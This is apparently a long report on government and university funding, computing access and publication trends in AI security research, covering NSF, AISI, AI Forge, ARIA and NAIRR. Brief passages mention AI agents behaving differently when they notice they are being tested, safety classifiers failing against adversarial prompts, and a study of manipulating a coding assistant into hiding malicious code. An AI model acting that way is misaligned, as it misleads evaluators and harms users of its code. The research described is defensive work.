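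Researchers can't assume that a trend among small models will continue in larger ones, either. Some companies publish small models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the version of Google's ShieldGemma with 2 billion weights was right 62.4 percent of the time, while the version with 9 billion was right 54.7 percent of the time. The larger version of Meta's LlamaGuard also did worse than the smaller one. All ten classifiers in one comparison did worse on new prompts than on prompts from public tests, and the one with the best overall score dropped the most.

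A university group can guard against some of these errors by combining methods. It can find an effect in an open-weight model, where it can trace the cause, and then run black-box tests on several commercial models. If the effect appears in all of them, it probably doesn't depend on how one company trains its models. If it doesn't appear, the group usually can't find out why.

Open-weight models also deserve study for their own sake. The robotic health attendant paper notes that privacy rules often make it hard for hospitals to send patients' data to an outside company, so many need a model they can run themselves. Findings about open-weight models apply directly to the products those hospitals use.

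### Who publishes what

Companies and universities publish on different parts of AI security. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington).

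The team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "robustness", then had a language model check the results. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. To avoid giving an institution too much credit for joint work, the team counted a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four as half an OpenAI paper. With this adjustment, papers on safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' output and 12 percent of the universities'.

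The language model then sorted the papers into eight topics. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for papers on risks that arise once people use AI products:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
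| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these subjects accounted for about 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'. The universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every one from the companies, but the ratio was nearly six to one on medical settings and more than six to one on misinformation. Companies published nearly as many papers as the universities only on false statements and coding errors, which their customers notice. That fits the argument that companies study problems that cost them money.

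Company research gets far more attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. But researchers may cite a company's paper because they use its model, so citations are a poor measure of who had the original idea.

The comparison is also limited because it leaves out every university outside the chosen six and any company research that stayed private. The language model assessed papers only by title and abstract. The search for medical papers used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. One OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seems to be missing, so the companies' lead in citations is probably larger than the study reports.

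AI safety research has grown quickly since 2019, at least at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. In 2019, nine of their 2,701 accepted papers were about AI safety, or 0.3 percent. In 2026, not yet including NeurIPS, 999 of 11,979 were, or 8.3 percent. These counts come from a language model that used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The borders between these classes are vague, and a different definition of safety would change the totals.

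The data doesn't cleanly separate university papers from company papers, but it includes a search for links to a list of safety organisations, companies and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the listed organisations, many of them presumably at universities. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers from all years, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together make up at most about 10 percent.

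Hao and colleagues found a similar balance in research on large general-purpose models. Classified by senior author, 4,851 of the papers they collected came from universities and 1,425 from companies. Universities averaged about eight papers each and companies about nine, but Google and Microsoft published more than any other institution. The number of GPUs was only weakly related to citations. Total computing power was more strongly related, though well-known institutions tend to have both more compute and more readers.

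Although the number of papers has grown, some topics still receive little attention. Interpretability was the largest safety topic at the three conferences, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Only five papers covered model organisms (deliberately flawed models), a topic that Delaney and colleagues found companies were neglecting, and only nine covered control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it may be working against its users. Control is one of the three main areas of the AI Forge programme, and on this evidence it has a stronger case for new public funding than the other two. The true numbers are higher, however, because researchers also publish a good deal of safety work outside these conferences.

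### How an AI agent found a weakness in HAWK

AI agents can now do some of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July that Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on general release, had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST was considering HAWK as a standard because it was meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

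Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 to run. One Anthropic researcher supervised them, mostly by giving practical advice such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break but were much weaker than their designers had thought. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day because longer keys would have made it too inefficient to compete.

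Public research had done much of the groundwork. At CWI, a Dutch research institute, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a certain hidden symmetry could roughly halve the scheme's security. They did not know how to find such a symmetry in HAWK, but Claude did. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. The university also notes that a human reached similar results later that week.

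An outside expert agrees with Ducas and van Gent, who might be expected to stress their own field's contribution. In his talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026), a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, says HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. However, Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so the company was probably some weeks ahead of the human who found something similar.

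### Do AI agents help universities or hurt them?

The HAWK attack cost $100,000, which a well-funded university group could afford. On Bagchi's figures, the same amount would pay a doctoral student's stipend for about three or four years. The £1 million grant described earlier included $390,000 for computing, enough for nearly four such attempts. But the HAWK attempt succeeded, and a group would also have to pay for attempts that failed. If one attempt in five worked, each discovery would cost about $500,000.

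Saarinen's own work shows how much an academic can do for less. In June 2026 another team announced an attack on HAWK that looked even more serious but depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent 48 hours testing it with two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts, and found that one of the assumptions failed. In another project, AI-assisted experiments led him to a method that broke five test keys in a public code-breaking challenge, three of them within minutes on a laptop. These keys were much harder than any that had been broken before the contest closed in 2024.

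Saarinen also worked with doctoral students at Monash University to write software for three new cryptographic schemes. Each implementation took one or two weeks, and he estimates that it would have taken five times as long without AI. That is a large gain for a professor who can't hire programmers. But Saarinen had to direct the AI models step by step, and an inexperienced student might not have known what to ask or when to doubt the answer.

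Access to the most capable models may become decisive because it could determine who gets to a result first. Cong Ling of Imperial College London, who worked on the attack that Saarinen refuted, wrote after Anthropic's announcement that AI had outpaced his group twice, by finding a better attack on HAWK and by helping a colleague find the mistake in the group's own attack. If a company's private model can solve a problem months before universities have a comparable model, academics may struggle to choose projects that the company won't finish first.

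The evidence so far suggests that having the best model helps with AI security research but isn't required. *CryptanalysisBench* tested five models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, and even the weakest broke 65 percent of the easier schemes. On the harder ones, the best model broke twice as many as the weakest. Vidoc Security Lab, a startup, reported results similar to Anthropic's when it used publicly available models to look for software flaws. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) quotes Vidoc's researchers as saying that the advantage is shifting away from model access and toward checking results and fixing flaws. Vidoc sells AI-based security, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

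Checking what AI models find is becoming a bottleneck. One model, Mythos Preview, needed a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to be confident the result was correct. Universities employ many of the people who could check such work faster, and Anthropic consulted academics about its findings. Checking could become an important job for universities, but it would leave companies to choose the research questions.

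Saarinen wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, so that neither companies nor governments control who can do the research. The June suspension supports his argument. An order against foreign nationals would especially harm universities, since many of their researchers come from abroad. A research group can also keep the same version of an open-weight model for as long as it needs and repeat its experiments.

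AI security research may benefit less from agents than cryptography does. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it against a key. A defence that an agent proposes for a language model is harder to check, because it may fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Many AI security experiments also involve training or running models, so the agents would need GPUs. In the 2022 survey by Gelles and colleagues, researchers had dropped projects for lack of people more often than for lack of compute. A group whose agents can write the code and plan the experiments may now run out of compute first.

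## What have governments paid for so far?

Governments have paid for AI security research at universities mostly through small programmes that ran for one or two rounds. NSF closed Safe Learning-Enabled Systems after a single call for proposals with two deadlines. Britain's Alignment Project awarded about £27 million and then stopped taking applications. AI Forge, the newest American programme, had announced no awards by late November 2026. The American and British governments have put larger sums into related work, such as using AI in science or running their own AI institutes.

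### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened this programme in February 2023 with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and listed its funding as $20 million. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, which NSF would pass on to researchers. If the $20 million includes that grant, private donors supplied a quarter of the programme's funding.

Applicants had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects at 15 institutions, an average of just under $1 million per project. That left roughly $9 million of the $20 million for the second round. NSF now lists the programme as archived, so researchers can no longer apply.

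Most of the first 11 projects concern machines that act in the physical world, such as cars, robots and power systems. Princeton's team set out to build a supervisor that monitors a self-driving car or home robot and steps in when it is about to do something unsafe. A University of Virginia team proposed to find rare but realistic traffic situations that make a car's software fail, then improve the software until it copes with them. Only two projects were clearly about AI that generates text or other content. In one, Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour.

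This balance probably reflects the date, since ChatGPT was about three months old when NSF published the call. Some of the questions are still relevant, though. Several teams studied what happens when a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained on, which is similar to what went wrong with Summer Yue's email agent. But the call excluded defence against attackers, so none of this money was meant for problems like prompt injection.

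The programme was also a small part of NSF's work on AI. NSF spent over $800 million on AI-related activities in the 2023 financial year, including about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*. The first round equals about 1.4 percent of that spending and 2 percent of the new projects. These percentages are only a rough guide because the $10.9 million covers several years and includes private money, and NSF also pays for research on trustworthy AI through other programmes.

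### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025, a fund open to researchers around the world. In February 2026 DSIT, the British department responsible for AISI, announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. *The Alignment Project*, the fund's page, puts the total at over £27 million and individual grants at £50,000 to £1 million.

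The average grant was therefore about £450,000. In the earlier illustrative £1 million budget, a researcher costs £60,000 a year and overhead adds £30,000. At those rates, an average grant would pay for one researcher for five years, and the smallest for about half a year. AISI can also give the winners cloud computing and credits for using companies' models, so they may not need to spend the grant on GPUs.

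An advisory board leads the project. DSIT names seven members, five of whom work at universities, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley. The other two come from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Applicants can come from fields including computer science and cognitive science. The fund also offers to connect them with private investors who might turn their work into a business, so some recipients may not be universities.

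Some of the money came from private and foreign funders. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The remaining £21 million or more came from AISI, two other British public bodies, and many companies and philanthropists, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Canadian and Australian government bodies also joined, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the initials CAISI with the American centre. British taxpayers' share can't be calculated without a figure for each funder.

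The joint fund does a little to reduce free-riding among countries. If Canada pays for part of a study in Britain, Canada gets a say in the research and Britain pays less. Any country can still read the results without paying, and most do.

DSIT promised a second round "this summer" in its February announcement. AISI has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. AISI gives no reason for the change in its notice.

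A missed round matters to a university beyond the sum involved. A professor who read the February announcement could reasonably have kept a postdoctoral researcher on for a few months, hoping for an autumn grant. When the round didn't open, the professor would have had to find the salary elsewhere or let the researcher go, quite possibly to an AI company.

### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge together and work closely on it with CAISI. When DARPA launched the programme on 1 June 2026, it published 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges.

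Some of these challenges suit universities well. One is to find out why an AI system fails only after a long series of steps, which requires only black-box access to the model. Another addresses a weakness in existing tests, where a capable agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. According to DARPA's research guide, the results of today's fixed tests do not credibly predict how an agent will perform in real use. A third is to produce a reliable record of how an AI system was made, including which parts of its code another AI wrote.

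DARPA began by asking universities what they could do. It gave them three weeks to reply and accepted one response from each, approved by a senior official such as the vice president for research. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it takes as proof of urgent demand. The number shows interest more than readiness to do the work, because replying took little effort and committed a university to nothing.

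#### How a team wins a project

The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition, and a Governing Council chooses the winners. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, describes the process. A university team first submits a proposal of up to five pages on one challenge. The council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then makes its final choice. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

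Each university may enter only one proposal per round. If it sends several, the organisers evaluate only the first that meets the rules. Carnegie Mellon, with its many AI research groups, gets the same single entry as the University of Central Arkansas. This is unusually even-handed in a field where departments' research budgets differ so widely. But large universities have to hold an internal contest first, which may eliminate good ideas.

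Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Other foreign researchers can take part, for example as a technical lead on a work visa, but they need approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents also have to submit the forms for foreign participants. The Alignment Project funded teams in eight countries, while AI Forge is limited to American universities and military academies. Because American computing departments depend heavily on students and staff from abroad, the restrictions could exclude some of the people best able to do the research.

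The organisers expect teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone reuse and adapt it. This makes the results close to a pure public good, because even a company that contributed nothing to the programme can build them into its products.

#### How much money, and for how long

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the notice that asked universities for responses, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards expected each year. The organisers capped first-round projects at $1.5 million, including overhead. Teams estimate their computing needs separately, outside the main budget.

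An AI Forge award gives a university a lot of money in a short time. The smaller grants in NSF's 2023 call were capped at $800,000, or about $267,000 a year over three years. An AI Forge project at the first round's limit would spend more than five times that annual amount in its single year. But one year is too short to fund a new student's whole doctorate, so the award will probably suit groups that already have experienced researchers and can move them to the project at once. DARPA seems to want such groups, since it asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected.

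The programme's total budget is less clear. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reproduces a release from the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The release lists AI Forge at $40 million among projects that interest both the department and NSF, but does not include the number of years. That amount would pay for 26 projects at the $1.5 million limit or 13 at $3 million each, and fewer if it also has to cover computing and Riverside Research's fees.

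By late August, 129 institutions had joined the programme's forum. If all of them applied in one round and the council chose ten, about one in 13 would win. The rest would have to wait for the next round, and the organisers expect to hold one roughly every six months.

#### Nine challenges in place of 15

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and it has already made large changes. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas for the second round. The new area, AI assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as its job and surroundings change. It also covers how to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, which DARPA had previously placed under interpretability. Anthropic's researchers faced a similar problem when they had to check Mythos Preview's attack on weakened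 AES. Controlling AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves is now a separate challenge within the control area.

Frequent revision makes sense when models' abilities grow so quickly. A list fixed for five years would soon include tests for abilities that every model has. But frequent revision also means that unsuccessful applicants can resubmit a revised idea only if it matches one of the new challenges. A group that spent the summer on a problem from the first list may find that it has been merged with another or dropped from the second list.

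#### Has anyone been paid?

The programme has apparently not funded any projects yet. In late August its website showed no active projects, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first round as closed to applications. The organisers had announced no awards by late November. However, the council could have chosen winners who are still negotiating their subcontracts. The website is also a poor guide to recent events, because in late November it still promised a schedule for 23 October.

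One of the partners, CAISI, has meanwhile been reorganised and renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. The report does not concern AI Forge, and DARPA and NSF could presumably run the competition without the centre. But the centre's role is to contribute the government's experience of testing frontier models, which would be harder to replace.

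### Other programmes

Several other programmes pay for AI security research or for work close to it. The table lists those with a known budget or limit.

| Programme | Country | Date | Sum | Recipients | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK | Announced in 2024 | Up to £4 million | 20 projects, 17 of them with a university | Protecting services and infrastructure that rely on AI |
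| Safeguarded AI | UK | Partly open in 2026 | £59 million | Universities, other organisations and independent researchers | Mathematical proof that AI-run systems are safe |
| Oxford and UCL laboratories | UK | June 2026 | £60 million | Laboratories at two universities | AI research |
| Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) | US | Financial year 2026 | $150 million | 20 teams from 57 institutions | Basic science for defence |

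#### Systemic Safety Grants

The UK AI Security Institute announced a set of research grants at the Seoul AI summit, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the winners, each of which received up to £200,000. Many of them study the people and organisations around an AI system. For instance, a team at Ulster University looked at the use of AI agents in judges' decisions, and one at Nottingham planned a way to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Other projects are more technical, such as work at Imperial College London on keeping data confidential while a model processes it.

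More than 300 applicants competed, and over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. An expert panel assessed those 82, and AISI made the final choice, selecting fewer than 7 percent of all applicants.

Competition on this scale takes up applicants' time, which doesn't appear in the programme's budget. If each of 300 applications took one person two weeks, they took 600 weeks in total, or about 13 working years. At £90,000 a year for a researcher and overhead, £4 million funds about 44 years of research. On these assumptions, applying took nearly a third as much time as the grants could fund, not counting reviewers' time. Some of that effort is useful, because writing a proposal can improve an idea and a rejected proposal can go to another funder. Still, the time involved is a reason to use short first-stage applications, as AI Forge and AISI's later Challenge Fund do.

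#### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that pays for risky research, is backing this programme with £59 million. That is more than twice the Alignment Project's funding and over five times NSF's first round, even before converting pounds to dollars.

ARIA's *Funded projects* explains the approach. Researchers write a mathematical description of the part of the world where a system will operate (the world model) and a precise statement of what the system must and must not do (the specification). The system must then come with a proof that it meets the specification in the world model. A separate program can check that proof quickly, even if it was very hard to find.

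For a warehouse robot controlled by a neural network, the world model would describe how the robot, the shelves and the workers can move, and the specification might require the robot to stay at least a metre from any person. A valid proof would cover every situation the world model allows, including ones that no tester thought of. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out the possibility that a worker might slip, the robot could still come too close to a worker who does.

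ARIA's teams include academics at Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Bristol and Pisa, as well as researchers without a university post. Several of the early theory projects have ended, and others are still running. ARIA now describes the programme's aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. In 2026 it was accepting applications for a cybersecurity part of the programme.

#### Laboratories, defence science and scholarships

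In June 2026 Oxford and UCL received £60 million for AI laboratories, more than twice what the Alignment Project awarded to 60 projects. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presents the grant as an acknowledgement that Britain can't match the largest technology companies by spending heavily on AI and computing. The grant is for AI in general, and only part of the laboratories' research is likely to concern security.

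Governments can also fund security research through programmes with a much broader purpose, such as the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which the US defence department has run since 1985 for teams from several universities and disciplines. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that reviewers read 451 short proposals, asked for 74 full ones and chose 20. The chosen projects include work on quantum devices and materials for hypersonic flight.

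One MURI project, a five-year, $7.5 million award to Rutgers, the University of Maryland and three other universities, aims to make AI more dependable (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). The team wants to combine machine learning, which is good at finding patterns but can be unreliable, with systems that follow explicit logical rules. It plans to test the resulting software on tasks such as emergency response. The award is more than two-thirds the size of NSF's first round for safe learning-enabled systems, but anyone who looked only at programmes with "safety" or "security" in the title would miss it.

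DARPA has long funded AI. Its AI Next campaign, which began in 2018, was worth more than $2 billion, according to the agency's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. The campaign covered methods for explaining and checking AI systems, along with many subjects unrelated to security. A later initiative, AI Forward, focused on whether people can trust AI systems.

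Governments also pay universities to teach. NSF has made the first awards under CyberAICorps, which expands an older scholarship programme for cybersecurity students. Universities in 11 American states lead the projects, according to USBE and Information Technology's *Next Generation Cybersecurity Experts for AI Era*. Their students learn to detect, respond to and investigate attacks when both attackers and defenders use AI. These awards will produce few research papers, but they could help with the shortage of auditors and testers sooner than doctoral grants would, since many of the students will finish in a couple of years.

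### Money for government institutes

A government can announce a large sum for AI security without giving universities much of it. The extra £120 million that Britain promised AISI in October 2026 is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded, even counting the companies' contributions. AISI needs much of its budget for its own work, since it has recruited over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and runs experiments on frontier models.

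Some of the new money may still reach universities, since AISI expects to run more academic grant programmes. If it set aside a quarter of the £120 million for them, universities would get £30 million, slightly more than the first round of the Alignment Project. At 5 percent, they would get £6 million. The national institutes in Germany and Japan don't fund outside research, so universities there would get none of their money.

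Spending on an institute can also help AI security. AISI's staff can test a model before its release, under agreements that a university group would struggle to get. But they can't replace universities in training new researchers, and the institute competes with universities for the same people. When an institute hires a professor's best postdoctoral researcher, the government gains expertise but weakens a laboratory it also wants to support.

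### The wider budget

NSF reports on its *Super Intelligence* page that it now invests over $700 million a year in AI. That is less than the $800 million reported for 2023, but both figures are minimums and NSF may have counted different things in each, so the difference is weak evidence of a cut. NSF's loss of staff is better documented, and it could particularly hurt new fields, because a programme like Safe Learning-Enabled Systems exists only if someone at the agency has time to design it and find partners.

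The White House does not plan to solve such problems mainly with money. Kratsios told a House committee that the research priorities for the 2027 financial year were meant to modernise how the government funds and conducts research, rather than simply to increase spending, according to GovCIO's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. This leaves open whether total spending will rise or fall. The priorities make the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, the government's central hub for AI-driven research.

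The Genesis Mission already has much more money than the programmes for AI security. In one set of awards, the Energy Department gave $159 million to 12 projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The projects use AI for tasks such as modelling a fusion device and designing enzymes. That is about four times the $40 million listed for AI Forge and nearly 15 times NSF's first round in 2023. National laboratories and companies will receive some of the money, so not all of it is university funding.

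These projects may benefit from security research. A laboratory that lets an AI agent run a particle accelerator has good reason to want the agent to do what its operators intend. But a scientist with a grant to design enzymes will normally study the agent's reliability only as far as the project requires. General methods that would help every laboratory are a public good within government too, so each department, like each company, is tempted to let others pay for them.

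### Why the sums don't add up to a total

NSF's first round, the Alignment Project, AI Forge, the Systemic Safety Grants and Safeguarded AI total roughly $168 million at $1.30 to the pound. This is not a sound estimate of what the two governments have paid universities for AI security research. For some sense of scale, Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 37 hours at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

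That sum includes private money, because companies and philanthropists contributed to the Alignment Project and to NSF's programme. It also includes money for recipients outside universities and AI Forge's $40 million, which is planned but has not reached anybody. ARIA runs Safeguarded AI and helps fund the Alignment Project, so the sum could count some money twice if ARIA's contribution came from the £59 million. The sum also combines funding over different periods, from a single year for an AI Forge project to several years for an NSF grant.

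It leaves out other spending, including NSF's second round and the Challenge Fund. The largest omission is probably research funded through general programmes, such as the $7.5 million MURI award or an ordinary NSF grant to a professor who works on adversarial robustness. To include these, somebody would have to read each grant's description and decide whether it counted. Two careful people could disagree about the MURI project, because its aim is reliable reasoning and its description never mentions attackers or misuse.

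US grants for AI research have become harder to search for because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to use the term "super intelligence". NSF is updating its website accordingly, and ExecutiveGov's account of the Energy Department's awards already uses "AI" for some projects and "SI" for others. Anyone who counts grants by searching for "artificial intelligence" could therefore see a sudden fall in late 2026 caused only by the change in terms.

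A worldwide figure would be even less reliable. Canada and Australia contribute to a British-run fund that pays researchers in eight countries, so the country that pays often isn't the one where the research happens. Counting spending by the European Union, Singapore and China would also require a common definition, and even the US agencies NSF and NIST have drawn the boundary of the subject in opposite places. Of the five budgets in the $168 million, only NSF's $10.9 million for the first 11 projects clearly went entirely to universities, and private donors may have paid part of that.

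## Can shared computers and access to company models narrow the gap?

Shared public computers can roughly double the computing power of a typical university group, and a few groups have received much more. But more computing power doesn't let researchers look inside a closed model. In 2026 two frontier companies let outside evaluators work alongside their own staff, but they chose nonprofits and small research companies, not universities.

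### Applying to NAIRR

NAIRR, the American computing programme that NSF leads, began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers a single point of access to many computers and services, most of which already existed. Universities and national laboratories run most of the computers, while companies contribute cloud computing, software and credits for their models.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains the application process. A professor writes up to three pages on the project's goal, the computing it needs, any technical help and the team. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee with a member from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines and may change the amounts. The professor gets an answer within three months and can start one to three weeks later. The team has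 12 months to use the allocation and must make its results public.

Reviewers closely check the arithmetic in requests for computing time. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) criticise a request for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants mentioned only experiments of 500 to 2,000 hours and never said how many they would run. A request the two rate as excellent lists 200 training runs in four groups, cites an earlier run that took 500 GPU-hours, and asks for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip.

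Applicants must also show that they have worked at a similar scale before, which favours groups that already have good machines. For other groups, NAIRR has a separate start-up route that offers up to three months on one machine, with a decision within two weeks. They can use this time to run small tests and base a larger request on the results.

Foreign citizens at American universities can use most of the machines, although they can't lead an AI Forge project. The committee could be a problem for security researchers, because a team that plans to attack a company's model may not want that company to read its proposal. Teams can keep their proposals from the other providers by asking only for government-funded resources, but then they don't get the companies' model credits.

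### What one group can do with an allocation

In 2024 CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that the pilot's first computers had the combined power of about 5,000 H100 chips. Most of that power came from Summit, an old supercomputer due to close that October. The total time NAIRR had allocated on these machines amounted to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Illinois's threshold for a frontier model is about 31 times that.

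By January 2026 the government-funded machines on offer included 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation at five centres. Other scientists use these too. Allen and Taufer put the pilot's reach at about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or 360 a year. If NAIRR had half the time on the 1,360 GPUs and shared it equally, each team would get

1,360 × 8,760 × 0.5 ÷ 360 ≈ 16,500 GPU-hours a year

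This estimate is rough because the half is a guess and the sum leaves out older chips and company donations. The average allocation is equivalent to almost two H100s running all year. In Michael and Middelkoop's example, an H100 works about twice as fast as an A100, so the allocation would match about four A100s running all year. A typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had at most that much, and usually less.

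An average allocation is enough to train the billion-weight Pythia model about 20 times, or to make about ten comparisons between a model trained with certain documents and one trained without them.

Awards of computing time vary widely. The University of Utah describes a project that received 20,000 hours on a computer called Delta to find ways to shrink language models without damaging what they have learned. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours for the Nobel Prize-winning chemist David Baker.

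In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used one of the largest computing awards, 200,000 A100-hours, to study a security question: how language models memorise private or copyrighted text. They ran 64 GPUs at once, a rate that would use up the award in about 130 days. Using the same number of hours on four GPUs would have taken nearly six years.

Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on ordinary text, then trained matching models on the same text with extra passages added, such as biographies and extracts from books. They chose at random how often each passage appeared, from never to 256 times, so they could measure how much each repetition increased memorisation even if some passages were easier to memorise than others.

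Wei and colleagues found that a model is more likely to memorise a password that appears once in its training text if the collection of text is small. Models also forgot sensitive passages that appeared only early in training. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by using more training text and putting the sensitive parts first. The experiment required control over training, so even full access to a company's finished model would not have been enough. The size of the effect could be different in a commercial model, because Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 30 times as many as Wei and colleagues used in their longest runs.

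### Who gets the time, and how much goes to security

There seems to be no published figure for the share of NAIRR's computing that goes to security research. One of the pilot's six focus areas covers interpretability, security and trust, but also AI for scientific discovery. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists work on the safety and security of language models among the first 35 projects, alongside work such as mapping permafrost from satellite images.

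NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents five projects, one of them plainly about security. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into hiding malicious code in normal-looking programs. Another project, at Northeastern University, will let researchers study the internal activity of large language models. The other three concern farm pests, cancer treatment and untying knots. NSF presumably chose the five for variety, so their mix of topics is weak evidence of the mix across NAIRR as a whole.

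National computing resources have mostly served the strongest universities. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at research-heavy universities made up about 71 percent of users and took about three-quarters of the computing time. Some concentration is natural, since those universities do most of the research. The figures also predate NAIRR, which promises access regardless of an institution's size.

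In September 2026 NSF set up an Operations Center to turn the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award provides $35 million over up to five years for running NAIRR, but not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A government task force had estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. That is about $430 million a year, compared with $7 million a year for the Operations Center, although other budgets pay for the computers.

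### Public computers in the states, Britain and elsewhere

The next large American investment is $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026. The hubs will give researchers and students access to new computers. NJIT's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* lists ten expected awards in each round, and the first proposals were due on 4 November. If the $100 million covers one round, the average hub would get $10 million. NSF wants states, universities and others to add to that. The hubs are for scientific discovery with AI in general, so security researchers will have to compete with everyone else.

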